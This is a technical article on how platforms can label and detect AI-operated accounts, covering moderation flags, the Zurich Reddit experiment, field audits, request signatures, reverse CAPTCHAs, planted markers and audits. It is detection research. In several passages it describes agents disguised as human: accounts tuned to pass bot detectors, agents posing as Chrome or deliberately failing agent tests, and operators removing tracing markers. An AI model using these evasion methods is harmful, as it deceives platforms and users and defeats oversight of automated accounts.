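| Change | AI-operated accounts with a flag | Flags on human-run accounts | How often the service flags delegated agents, compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 75% | Half as often |
| The service flags every abusive agent | 2.1% | 64% | Half as often |
| 10,000 of the 50,000 agents are abusive | 12.1% | 24% | Half as often |
| The service flags 1% of delegated agents | 2.2% | 64% | Five times as often |
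| The service flags 0.05% of human-run accounts | 1.3% | 42% | Twice as often |

Flag coverage is low mainly because most agents in the example are harmless. If the service flags few delegated agents, coverage can't be much higher than the share of agents that are abusive, however good the moderators are.

Whether delegated agents look innocent to the classifier depends on two assumed flag rates, 0.1% and 0.2%, and no service appears to have published either. Delegated agents could well be flagged more often than people, at least when they run in the cloud, because a cloud agent's first logins resemble a thief's. The classifier would then find more AI-operated accounts, but mostly those run by cloud agents, and it would still miss agents that work in the owner's browser.

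The flag rate for people also combines honest owners with fraudsters. Suppose half of the 1,900 flags on human-run accounts are for real fraudsters. The other half would then fall on 0.1% of honest owners, the same rate as for delegated agents. A classifier that could recognise the fraudsters from other features would treat an agent's traits as neutral instead of as signs of innocence, but it would be no better at finding delegated agents.

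### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Measuring how often a platform flags AI-operated accounts requires knowing which accounts are AI-operated, and this is rarely known. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) attributes the frequent failure of AI-text detectors on real platforms to a lack of reliable labels.

A rare exception is an experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used 34 accounts to post AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their views. The researchers told the forum's moderators in March, and the moderators told the public on 26 April 2025. By then Reddit had removed 21 of the 34 accounts, as Alpert and Adams (2025) report in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*. The researchers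 said Reddit's automated spam filters had shadowbanned these accounts, hiding their posts from other users.

According to the researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote 16 candidate replies to a post, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the comment, and a semi-automated account posted it after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours.

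Reddit's coverage was therefore 62%, close to the invented 60% for abusive agents. With only 34 accounts, the 95% confidence interval is about 45% to 76%, and even that range is valid only if Reddit caught each account independently. One team ran them all, so a single shared trait could have exposed many at once.

#### Why Reddit removed the accounts

Reddit has not explained how it identified the 21 accounts. The moderators' announcement, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), gives only a general reason, violations of the terms of service. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit's chief legal officer said that the company had detected many of these "fake accounts" but had not known about the experiment.

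Reddit could have caught the Zurich accounts without noticing that an AI wrote the comments. They were created for the experiment, and new accounts are often suspect. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that, among Twitter users whose sampled post was inoffensive, the median account age was 112 days for those Twitter had suspended and 1,035 days for the others. Some of the Zurich accounts also posed as people with particular experiences, such as a trauma counsellor. A moderator told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*) that this broke Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation, which applies to people too.

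The experiment had no comparison group of new accounts on which people wrote similar comments. If Reddit would have removed 60% of those as well, its flags carried almost no information about AI. A comparison group can have a high suspension rate. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examined Chinese-language accounts on X, which had suspended 97% of those the researchers identified as coordinated and 22% of a random sample of the rest. X does not publish its reasons for individual suspensions, so the researchers warn against treating these figures as a measure of accuracy.

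#### What the accounts can represent

The accounts were only partly AI-operated, because a researcher approved every comment before it was posted. They also broke the forum's rules, so their removal rate is no evidence of how often well-behaved delegated agents are removed.

The coverage figure also depends on when the flags are collected. Reddit banned the last 13 accounts only because of the researchers' disclosure, but an engineer who collected the flags in May 2025 would have found 100% coverage. The public archive of the comments is also incomplete. When Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed it in *How Far Did They Go?*, they had data from 33 of the 34 accounts.

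### Other field tests

Several teams have run or bought automated accounts on real platforms and recorded how many the platforms removed. *Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) tested how platforms enforce their rules on bots. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar and colleagues, 2025) and *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used automated accounts to study TikTok's recommendations. For NATO's communications research centre, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, bought fake likes, comments and followers and tracked the accounts that supplied them.

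| Study | Platform and date | Accounts | Who chose the actions | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radivojevic and colleagues | Eight platforms, June–July 2024 | One at a time on each platform | A script, with AI-made posts | Three on Facebook and three on Instagram |
| Mosnar and colleagues | TikTok, January–February 2025 | Two for each test | A script | 5 during the study and 15 found later |
| Pecher and colleagues | TikTok, September 2025 and January 2026 | 68 | A language model, which decided what to watch, like and bookmark | None or one |
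| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Seven platforms, September–November 2025 | 30,011 | Unknown | 50.4% on average after five weeks |

Only Pecher and colleagues let an AI decide what the accounts did. They report no bans in their main text but mention in an appendix one account that TikTok banned after the first day. They had checked their set-up against bot detectors beforehand, so the low ban count comes from accounts prepared to look ordinary.

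The removal rate was much lower for these accounts, which only watched, liked and bookmarked videos, than for the Zurich accounts, which argued with people. This fits the idea that platforms respond to visible behaviour rather than to AI operation itself. But the two tests differ in platform, date and preparation, and TikTok removed few accounts of any kind. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that it removed only 4% of the accounts that supplied their fake engagement.

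When the researchers could guess why a platform had removed an account, the suspected reason had little to do with AI. Radivojevic and colleagues noticed that suspensions on Facebook and Instagram quickly followed several logins in a row. Their fourth account on each platform stayed up, although it was just as automated. Both TikTok teams suspected that their connections appeared to come from the wrong country. A login classifier trained on such flags would learn to detect repeated logins and odd locations, which are also common among forgetful owners and travellers.

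Flags can arrive slowly. Mosnar and colleagues found 15 bans, three quarters of the total, only after their study had ended.

Coverage also varies too much between platforms to apply one platform's figure to another. The 50.4% in the NATO study is the plain average of seven removal rates, which range from 4% on TikTok to 96% on the Russian network VKontakte. In 2024 the average was 13%. The accounts in the study sold fake engagement, and the study does not establish how many were AI-operated.

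### Nobody to complain

The owner of a hijacked account has a reason to report it, but an owner who delegates tasks to an AI agent chose to use it and is usually content with it. If the agent orders the wrong shoes, the owner may complain to the shop or the agent's maker, but neither complaint is likely to get the account flagged.

Other users may not notice anything either. According to the Zurich researchers, no one on r/ChangeMyView raised the concern that an AI might have written their accounts' comments during the experiment. Some AI-operated accounts post nothing for other users to judge. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 such accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024. The language model decided which posts to like, which authors to follow and which replies to read.

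Even when people suspect an account is a bot, it may not be flagged. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) examined accounts that people had looked up in Botometer, a tool that estimates how bot-like an account is. Of 2,500 accounts that had stayed active after the first look-up, the platform had suspended 13.3% by August 2026. The share was somewhat lower among 2,500 accounts that had fallen silent, so an account can go silent without ever receiving a flag. The study does not show how many bots the platform missed, because some of the suspicions were presumably wrong.

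### No takeover date

In a takeover, the flagging lag begins when the thief gains control. An account that an agent has run since its first day has no takeover date, so the lag has no starting point. This would be true of the accounts described in *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), which relays a New York Times report that groups linked to Iran, China and Israel used AI agents to create fake accounts and then post from them.

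The measured lag before a flag depends on the starting point an engineer chooses. Suppose an agent opens an account on day 1, posts harmlessly for weeks, sends its first spam on day 40 and gets a flag on day 43. The lag is 42 days from the opening of the account and three days from the first spam. The three-day figure is useful if the target is harm, and the 42-day figure if the target is AI operation. An engineer targeting AI operation can't measure a lag for a delegated agent that never gets a flag.

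The buffer window also serves no purpose in an account that an agent has always run, because there are no owner's logins to keep clean. A classifier for AI operation needs the agent's logins anyway. With a one-week data window and a one-week buffer, the engineer would drop every abusive agent's account that was first flagged during those two weeks, although these accounts would be good training examples. The stricter rules in the 2016 study would remove even more, because they exclude new accounts as possible fakes.

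Many agents' accounts may not last long enough for a classifier that needs seven days of logins. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) measured the time between the first and last recorded action of 15,082 accounts on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. The median was about two and a half minutes, and only 13.1% of accounts were still active after 72 hours. The true lifespans are probably longer, because accounts that joined late in the study had less time to be observed. Moltbook was also a novelty that many people may have tried only once.

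No flag records the date when an owner starts using a delegated agent, and the owner may go back to doing everything personally the next day. Even if an engineer had the right labels but kept the old windows, the classifier would predict which owners were about to adopt an agent rather than identify the accounts that agents were already using.

### Shared accounts

A flag applies to a whole account. Suppose the owner of the Leeds account has 15 sessions in a week and an agent runs another five. The engineer mislabels 75% of the sessions by labeling the account as AI-operated, or 25% by labeling it as human-run. The features also mix both kinds of session, so the agent's five sessions may hardly change the weekly counts.

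Labeling each session would avoid this problem, but a flag rarely shows which session led to it. A moderator who flags an account because of an odd message may not know whether the owner or the agent sent it.

Labels on whole accounts can also go out of date. On Moltbook, Li classed 9.2% of active accounts as autonomous between 30 January and 2 February 2026, and 39.3% between 7 and 10 February. Part of the change came from different accounts being active. Of 629 accounts he first classed as autonomous, 474 posted nothing in the later period. His timing measure is also a doubtful guide to who was in control. The figures show how quickly the mix of accounts on a service can change, but not how often one account switched between a person and an agent.

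Session labels would not settle every case, either. In the Zurich experiment, an AI wrote each comment and a person approved it. To label such a session, the engineer first has to decide whether approving an action counts as choosing it.

### Agents change before flags accumulate

A classifier needs many examples of each kind of agent. Suppose the 649 flags on AI-operated accounts in the example took a year to collect, and the flagged accounts were split evenly among five agent products. The service would gain about 11 flags per product per month. If each product changed its browser or sign-in method every two months, the engineer would have about 22 flagged accounts for each version before it was replaced. Nearly all of them would be abusive, and fewer than two would come from delegated agents.

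The training windows add several more weeks of delay. However, not every change to an agent affects login records. Using a new language model in the same browser may leave the same trace at sign-in, while moving from a data centre to home broadband connections would completely change the location and network counts.

Takeover classifiers also need updating for new methods, but thieves often reuse old ones, and an owner's habits can last for years. An update to one company's agent can change how thousands of accounts behave overnight, including accounts that have done nothing wrong and will never be flagged.

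The known cases also become outdated quickly. The Zurich comments came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, which newer models have since replaced. Reddit's 62% figure comes from accounts from that winter and may be a poor guide to the accounts that agents run now.

### When flags are the right labels

A platform may reasonably not care who operates an account. An email service that wants less spam can treat a spammer the same way whether the spammer is a person or an agent. The flags in the example are quite good labels for this purpose. They cover 60% of the abusive agents, the 49,000 delegated agents belong among the negative examples, and a flag on a human fraudster is a correct positive.

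This defence holds if the service responds to harm in the same way whoever causes it, and if its flags cover harm by agents about as well as harm by people. A service could fail the second condition without noticing. If coverage of abusive agents fell from 60% to 20%, the total number of flags in the example would fall by 16%, from 2,549 to 2,149, which the service could mistake for a month with less abuse. To find the cause, it would have to know which accounts agents operated, so even a platform that cares only about harm needs some labels for AI operation.

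The defence fails when the rule concerns the operator. X took this position in July 2026, when it posted live updates for about a day on a campaign against chatbot accounts (Montti, 2026, *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*). *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts and narrates the sweep live* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, objected to the use of AI to engage with users without a human in the loop. Flags from such a campaign are closer to labels for AI operation than ordinary spam flags are. But Bier also said that most of the accounts were spamming posts about AI to gain followers, so the campaign mainly caught agents that were a nuisance and probably missed any that only read their owners' timelines.

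On r/ChangeMyView, the question of whether a comment is harmful is hard to separate from the question of whether an AI wrote it. The Zurich researchers reviewed each comment to make sure it was harmless, but the moderators considered undisclosed AI comments harmful in themselves. A reviewer who judged the comments one at a time, without knowing their origin, could have approved many that the moderators would have removed.

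Banks that require customers to log in themselves also restrict who may operate an account. If the service in the example were such a bank, all 49,000 delegated agents would be breaking its rules, but it would have flagged only 49 of them.

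## Other ways to label AI-operated accounts

Labels for AI-operated accounts can come from experiments, from agents and their owners, from the companies that run the language models, or from checks on randomly chosen accounts. Most of these sources cover only some kinds of AI agent, so a classifier trained on one source may learn the traits of those agents rather than those of AI agents in general.

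### Controlled trials

In a controlled trial, researchers know who operates each session because they set up the sessions. Wang and colleagues gave each visitor a separate copy of their test website, at an address containing ten random characters. The server returned an error for every other address, which kept stray crawlers out of the data. Fayolle and colleagues put a fresh code on the page at each visit, and the agent had to send it back in a form along with a cookie from its first request. This confirmed that the agent had used the live page and not a stored copy.

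These labels are very reliable, although a student who secretly let an agent do the task would still be labeled human. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) added scripts to the comparison. Twelve people, several scripts and three agents did three shopping tasks, and the researchers tested four classifiers on tasks and people not in the training data. A random forest sorted all 600 test visits correctly, while logistic regression mistook 47 of the 360 script visits for agents. No classifier misjudged a human visit, but the 24 human visits in the test came from only four people.

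Researchers tend to test agents they can obtain and automate. Wang and colleagues left out Google's Project Mariner because it could not complete the tasks. All three agents in Xu and Li's trial used the same family of language model. The visitors also had no accounts with a sign-in history that a login classifier could use.

### Test accounts run by the platform

A platform can run agents in accounts on its own service and record when each agent starts and stops. This produces real login records with a known operator and start date, which moderation flags do not provide.

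Even a large set of agent sessions can lack variety. All the agent sessions that Choudhary and colleagues recorded used Claude and the same automation program, and a platform's test accounts could be similarly uniform. If staff open new accounts for testing and run them from the office, a classifier can recognise the agents by the accounts' age and shared network.

Volunteers who let agents into their own long-held accounts would give a better sample, especially if they noted each time they took over from the agent. But people who volunteer probably like agents and have nothing to hide. To get examples of hijacked accounts, the platform would need a red team to sign in to test accounts from elsewhere and give an agent the instructions a thief would give.

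### Agents that sign their requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets an agent identify itself with a cryptographic signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

1. The agent's provider creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a web address.
2. The agent adds that web address and a signature to each request. The signature covers at least the name of the site and includes a creation time and an expiry time.
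3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature.

A valid signature shows that someone with the provider's private key signed the request. If the signature covers only the site's name, anyone who copies it can reuse it for other pages on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major therefore recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Agents can also make the signature cover the particular page.

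The signature does not show who is directing the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it has permission. It also does not prove that an AI is involved, because a provider could sign requests from an ordinary script, so the service needs its own list of signers that run AI agents. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* makes a related distinction between bots that work for one company and agents that work for individual users.

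Most requests have no signature, and Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is not evidence about the sender. They also distinguish an invalid signature from one that the site could not check, for instance because the provider's server was down. An engineer should label sessions without a verified signature "unknown", not "human".

#### Adoption

Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Another 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. HUMAN Security gives each product's share of the agent traffic it saw in June 2026:

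| Product | Share of agent traffic |
|---|---|
| Comet | 47.6% |
| Claude | 20.8% |
| Atlas | 16.5% |
| ChatGPT Agent | 7.0% |

If ChatGPT Agent was still the only one of these agents to sign its requests, and a service had the same mix of agents, signatures would label about 700 of every 10,000 agent requests. An engineer who labeled the other 9,300 as human would train the classifier to classify requests from Comet and Claude as human.

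More agents may sign their requests in future. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites for other companies, already checks these signatures. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adopted the proposal, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, as a working-group draft on 1 September 2026 (IETF, 2026, document history). A rival proposal, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), would produce less informative labels. It aims to let sites separate wanted from unwanted bots without tying a request to a particular sender, so an engineer could not tell which product had sent it.

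#### Why signed agents are unusual

Agents that identify themselves may lose access to websites. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) sent popular websites nearly identical requests that named different software. About 21% of sites refused a request that named ChatGPT's page fetcher but accepted one that named Chrome. Only 0.5% refused a request that named Firefox but accepted one that named Chrome.

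A service that labelled visitors by name alone would have recorded the researchers' crawler as ChatGPT, though they had no connection with OpenAI. Site operators seem to be aware of this problem. Some pages refused the researchers' imitation of Anthropic's fetcher, but the real fetcher, which connects from addresses that Anthropic publishes, received 77% of them.

These programs fetch pages and do not operate accounts, so the refusal rates may not apply to signed-in agents, but the incentives are probably similar. A large company can gain access by proving its agent's identity, while the maker of a small open-source agent may do better by posing as Chrome. Criminals have even less reason to sign. A classifier trained on signed sessions would therefore learn mostly from cooperative agents made by large companies. The engineer should at least remove the signature from the features, or the classifier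 will just learn to detect it.

### Tests that ask a visitor to show it is an agent

Xu and Li propose a kind of reverse CAPTCHA, which language models should pass and simple programs should fail. The server fills a template with random facts to create a report of about 800 words, then presents a question about it. For example, one report describes laboratory measurements of six substances, and the question is which of two receptors had the higher value. The server already has the answer because it generated the facts.

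Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, with individual scores from 85% to 100%. Two simple scripts scored 21% and 4%. If scripts are common, even one that scores 21% could account for most of the passes. For example, if 100 agents and 900 copies of the better script answered one question each, about 97 agents and 189 scripts would pass, so agents would make up only 34% of the passes. Requiring three correct answers in a row would raise this share to about 92%, if success on one question did not affect the chance of success on the next.

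If a client passes the test, a language model probably helped with the answer. Xu and Li point out that a client can use a model for the test and a script afterwards. They did not give the test to people, who could presumably also answer it, but more slowly. The models typically took one to six seconds, while a person would need several minutes to read the report, but could paste it into a chatbot instead.

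The test misses any agent meant to look human, because the agent can give a wrong answer or none. An agent may also fail for unrelated reasons. For example, Claude's safety filter stopped it from answering two questions about food safety. The agents that pass are those whose makers and owners want the service to recognise them, so the test has the same bias as signatures.

### Planted markers

Agents that do not cooperate may still leave evidence with the company that runs their language model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find it. An investigator places distinctive content, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message, where the agent will read it, and notes the time. The company then searches its logs from around that time for the content to identify the customer account behind the session.

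An agent's operator can remove or rewrite such codes before the model sees them, so the researchers also tested combinations of less obvious properties, such as the topic and tone of a message. The investigator secretly picks several properties from a longer list, and the company looks for sessions with enough of them.

| Conversations in the test | Properties planted | Properties needed for a match | Marked conversations found | Unmarked conversations matched |
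|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser rule | 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Stricter rule | 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 0.2% |

If the company searched 10,000 unrelated conversations, the looser rule would produce about 150 false matches and the stricter rule about 20. The looser rule found only 19% of marked conversations when an adversary knew the full list of properties and rewrote any it noticed. These results come from synthetic conversations, not a model company's real logs.

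A match with a random code is strong evidence that a model read the message, but not that an agent operated the account. The owner of the Leeds account might have copied the message into a chatbot to ask what it meant. The method also misses agents whose operators run a model on their own computers, and it requires the model company's cooperation.

Chocron and colleagues intend the method for investigating harm. They recommend that only authorised parties make requests and that someone review each match before acting on it. Searching customers' conversations just to collect training data would be hard to justify, so labels from this source would come mostly from harmful agents, whereas labels from signatures over-represent harmless ones.

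### Owners' declarations

A service can ask owners whether they use an agent, either in the account settings or just after a session. Asking just after a session is better because the owner is more likely to remember which actions were the agent's. A setting can become outdated when the owner stops using the agent, but it can record when the owner started.

Owners who are asked whether they use an agent have little reason to say yes if they could lose access to their accounts. At a bank that requires customers to log in themselves, saying yes means admitting that they broke the rules. A promise not to penalise honest answers would help, but some owners may still answer wrongly because they do not know that a browser feature counts as an agent. A thief who controls the account can also answer for the owner, so the service should send the question to a phone or address that it verified before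 the session.

### A random audit

The other sources cannot show how common AI-operated accounts are, because they do not reach all agents equally. For that, the service needs to investigate accounts chosen at random. If the expected base rate is p and the acceptable margin of error is E, the number of accounts needed at 95% confidence is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

To estimate a base rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points:

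n = 3.8416 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002² ≈ 9,508

The sample would contain about 95 AI-operated accounts. Other targets require very different numbers:

| Base rate | Margin of error | Accounts to audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 points | 1,522 |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 9,508 |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 38,032 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 points | 95,944 |

The formula is valid only if the service learns the truth about every account in the sample. Suppose half of ordinary owners answer the auditors, but only a quarter of owners with agents do. The audit would then find a base rate of about 0.5% instead of the true 1%, and a larger sample would narrow the margin of error without correcting the bias.

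Auditors' mistakes also distort the estimate. If 1% of accounts are AI-operated, and auditors recognise 80% of those but mistake 0.5% of human-run accounts for AI-operated ones, the estimate would be 1.3%. The service can measure these error rates by mixing in test accounts whose operator it knows. It should also specify the period a label covers, for instance "an agent ran at least one session last week", since an owner may use an agent only occasionally.

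Ninety-five AI-operated accounts are too few to train a classifier on many kinds of agent, but they are useful for testing one. The audit is the only source here that can show how a classifier performs on the service's actual mix of accounts.

### Building one training set

Suppose an email service wants to find sessions that an agent operates.

#### 1. Use sessions as the unit

Each row describes one session, from a sign-in or renewal until, say, 30 minutes without activity. If the owner takes over partway through and the label source records the time, the engineer splits the session there. The features can still include comparisons with earlier sessions in the same account.

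#### 2. Label the operator and the harm separately

| Session | Operator | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| The owner reads mail and confirms this in an audit | Human | No |
| A program downloads a backup every night | Scripted bot | No |
| A volunteer's agent sorts the inbox | Agent | No |
| A red team's agent plays a thief in a test account | Agent | Yes, simulated |
| A person sends phishing messages from a stolen account | Human | Yes |
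| A signed agent opens the account, and nobody investigates further | Agent | Unknown |
| An unsigned session that nobody has checked | Unknown | Unknown |

The engineer also needs a rule for borderline cases. One option is to label a session "agent" if an AI chose the actions, even if a person approved them, and to record the approval separately.

Unknown sessions should not serve as human examples. Methods for learning from positive and unlabeled examples can use them, but signatures break the assumption that every agent is equally likely to get a label. Each label should include its source and the date it arrived, so that the engineer can use the sources differently:

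| Source | Operators it can identify | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trials | Human, scripted bot, agent | Finding promising features |
| Test accounts and volunteers | Scripted bot, agent | Training |
| Signed requests | Agent, if the signer is known | Training, with a limit on each product's share |
| Agent tests | Agent, with some doubt | Supporting other evidence |
| Planted markers | Agent, after further investigation | Investigating harm |
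| Owners' declarations | Human, agent | Training |
| Random audit | All three, if auditors can tell | Final testing and the base rate |

#### 3. Fix the features before the label date

The engineer computes the features when the session ends and stores them unchanged, so that activity caused by the audit cannot affect them. For example, if an auditor writes to the owner on 20 September about a session on 10 September, and the owner signs in the next day to reply, the features must not reflect that sign-in. The engineer also removes anything the labelling created, such as special page addresses or the text of a marker.

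#### 4. Set the buffer by the slowest label source

Unlike the buffer in the takeover forecast, this one only gives the labels time to arrive before training begins.

A signature gives a label immediately, while an owner may take weeks to answer an auditor. If past records show that 95% of answers arrive within 28 days, the schedule could be:

| Dates in 2026 | Use |
|---|---|
| 1–30 September | Training sessions |
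| 1–28 October | Buffer, while labels arrive |
| 29 October–25 November | Test sessions |
| 26 November–23 December | Waiting for test labels |

All sources should share this buffer. If the engineer kept adding signed sessions until the last day, the newest examples would nearly all come from cooperative agents. With the buffer, the training sessions are four to eight weeks old when the classifier goes into use, and some agents will have changed by then. Harm labels can take months, so the engineer should train a separate classifier for harm rather than delay the one for operators.

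#### 5. Test on what the classifier has not seen

| What is new in the test set | The shortcut it would expose |
|---|---|
| Time period | Recognising one version of an agent |
| Accounts | Remembering which owners use agents |
| Devices | Recognising the test computers |
| Agent family | Recognising one maker's software |

New devices matter because the browser-based classifier that Nilforushan and colleagues tested did little better than guessing on them. Brand names are a poor way to separate agent families, because Browser Use, Skyvern and several other products control the browser through Playwright or something very similar, as Choudhary and colleagues note. A classifier trained on Skyvern and tested on Browser Use may therefore only have to recognise the same automation software.

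The training data should also include scripts that use this software, so that the classifier does not just learn to detect the software. In Xu and Li's trial, scripts and agents that used the same tools had identical network fingerprints.

Combining all these tests wastes a lot of data. If the engineer reserves a fifth each of accounts, devices and agent families, and these are independent, only 0.8% of agent sessions are new in all three respects (0.2³). About 51% contain nothing reserved and can go into training (0.8³). The other 48% mix reserved and unreserved elements, so they fit neither set. Running a separate test for each row of the table and keeping one small combined test for the end is more practical.

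### Privacy and people who look like agents

Login telemetry may not contain enough information to detect a local agent, which gives services a reason to record typing and pointer movement as well. These recordings can reveal what people write and how they move. A service can reduce this risk by storing the time between keys but not the keys, excluding password fields, and deleting the raw events after computing the features.

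Wang and colleagues hashed their participants' IP addresses, replacing each with a code. A service that does this should add a secret key, because there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and a computer can hash them all to find which one matches a code. Text is harder to make anonymous. Chocron and colleagues withheld their hacking agent's conversation logs because they could not remove the personal information in some of them without distorting the data.

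An overall false positive rate can hide how often a classifier mistakes people who use assistive tools, such as dictation software, for agents. Suppose agents run 10,000 of a service's 1,000,000 sessions, and people who use assistive tools account for 2% of the human sessions.

| Sessions | Number | Share classed as agents | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 |
| People who use assistive tools | 19,800 | 30% | 5,940 |
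| Other people | 970,200 | 0.1% | 970 |

The overall false positive rate is only 0.7%, but 86% of the false alarms affect people who use assistive tools. The service should recruit these users for its trials and report their false positive rate separately. It should not try to infer from behaviour who has a disability, or make customers disclose one to avoid being blocked.

### Matching the response to the evidence

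For services that want to admit agents but keep scripts out, Xu and Li suggest giving each client a score from 0 to 100 and requiring a higher score for some actions than for others. An agent gets 100 if it passes their test or presents a verified declaration, but neither is evidence that the account owner gave it permission, so they combine the score with the service's existing access controls.

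An email service or bank could use similar levels to decide how to treat a suspected agent:

| Evidence | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| No signature and a low classifier score | None |
| A moderate score | Ask the owner afterwards, without restricting the account |
| A high score before a payment or password change | Ask the owner to confirm on a device the service already trusts |
| A verified signature | Apply the service's rules for agents, and still confirm sensitive actions |
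| Separate evidence of theft or spam | Restrict the account, with human review and a way to appeal |

The confirmation request should work with a screen reader and allow plenty of time, since many people who receive it by mistake may use assistive tools. The service can also use the owners' answers as new training labels, provided it asks the same question of a small random sample of owners whose sessions have low scores.
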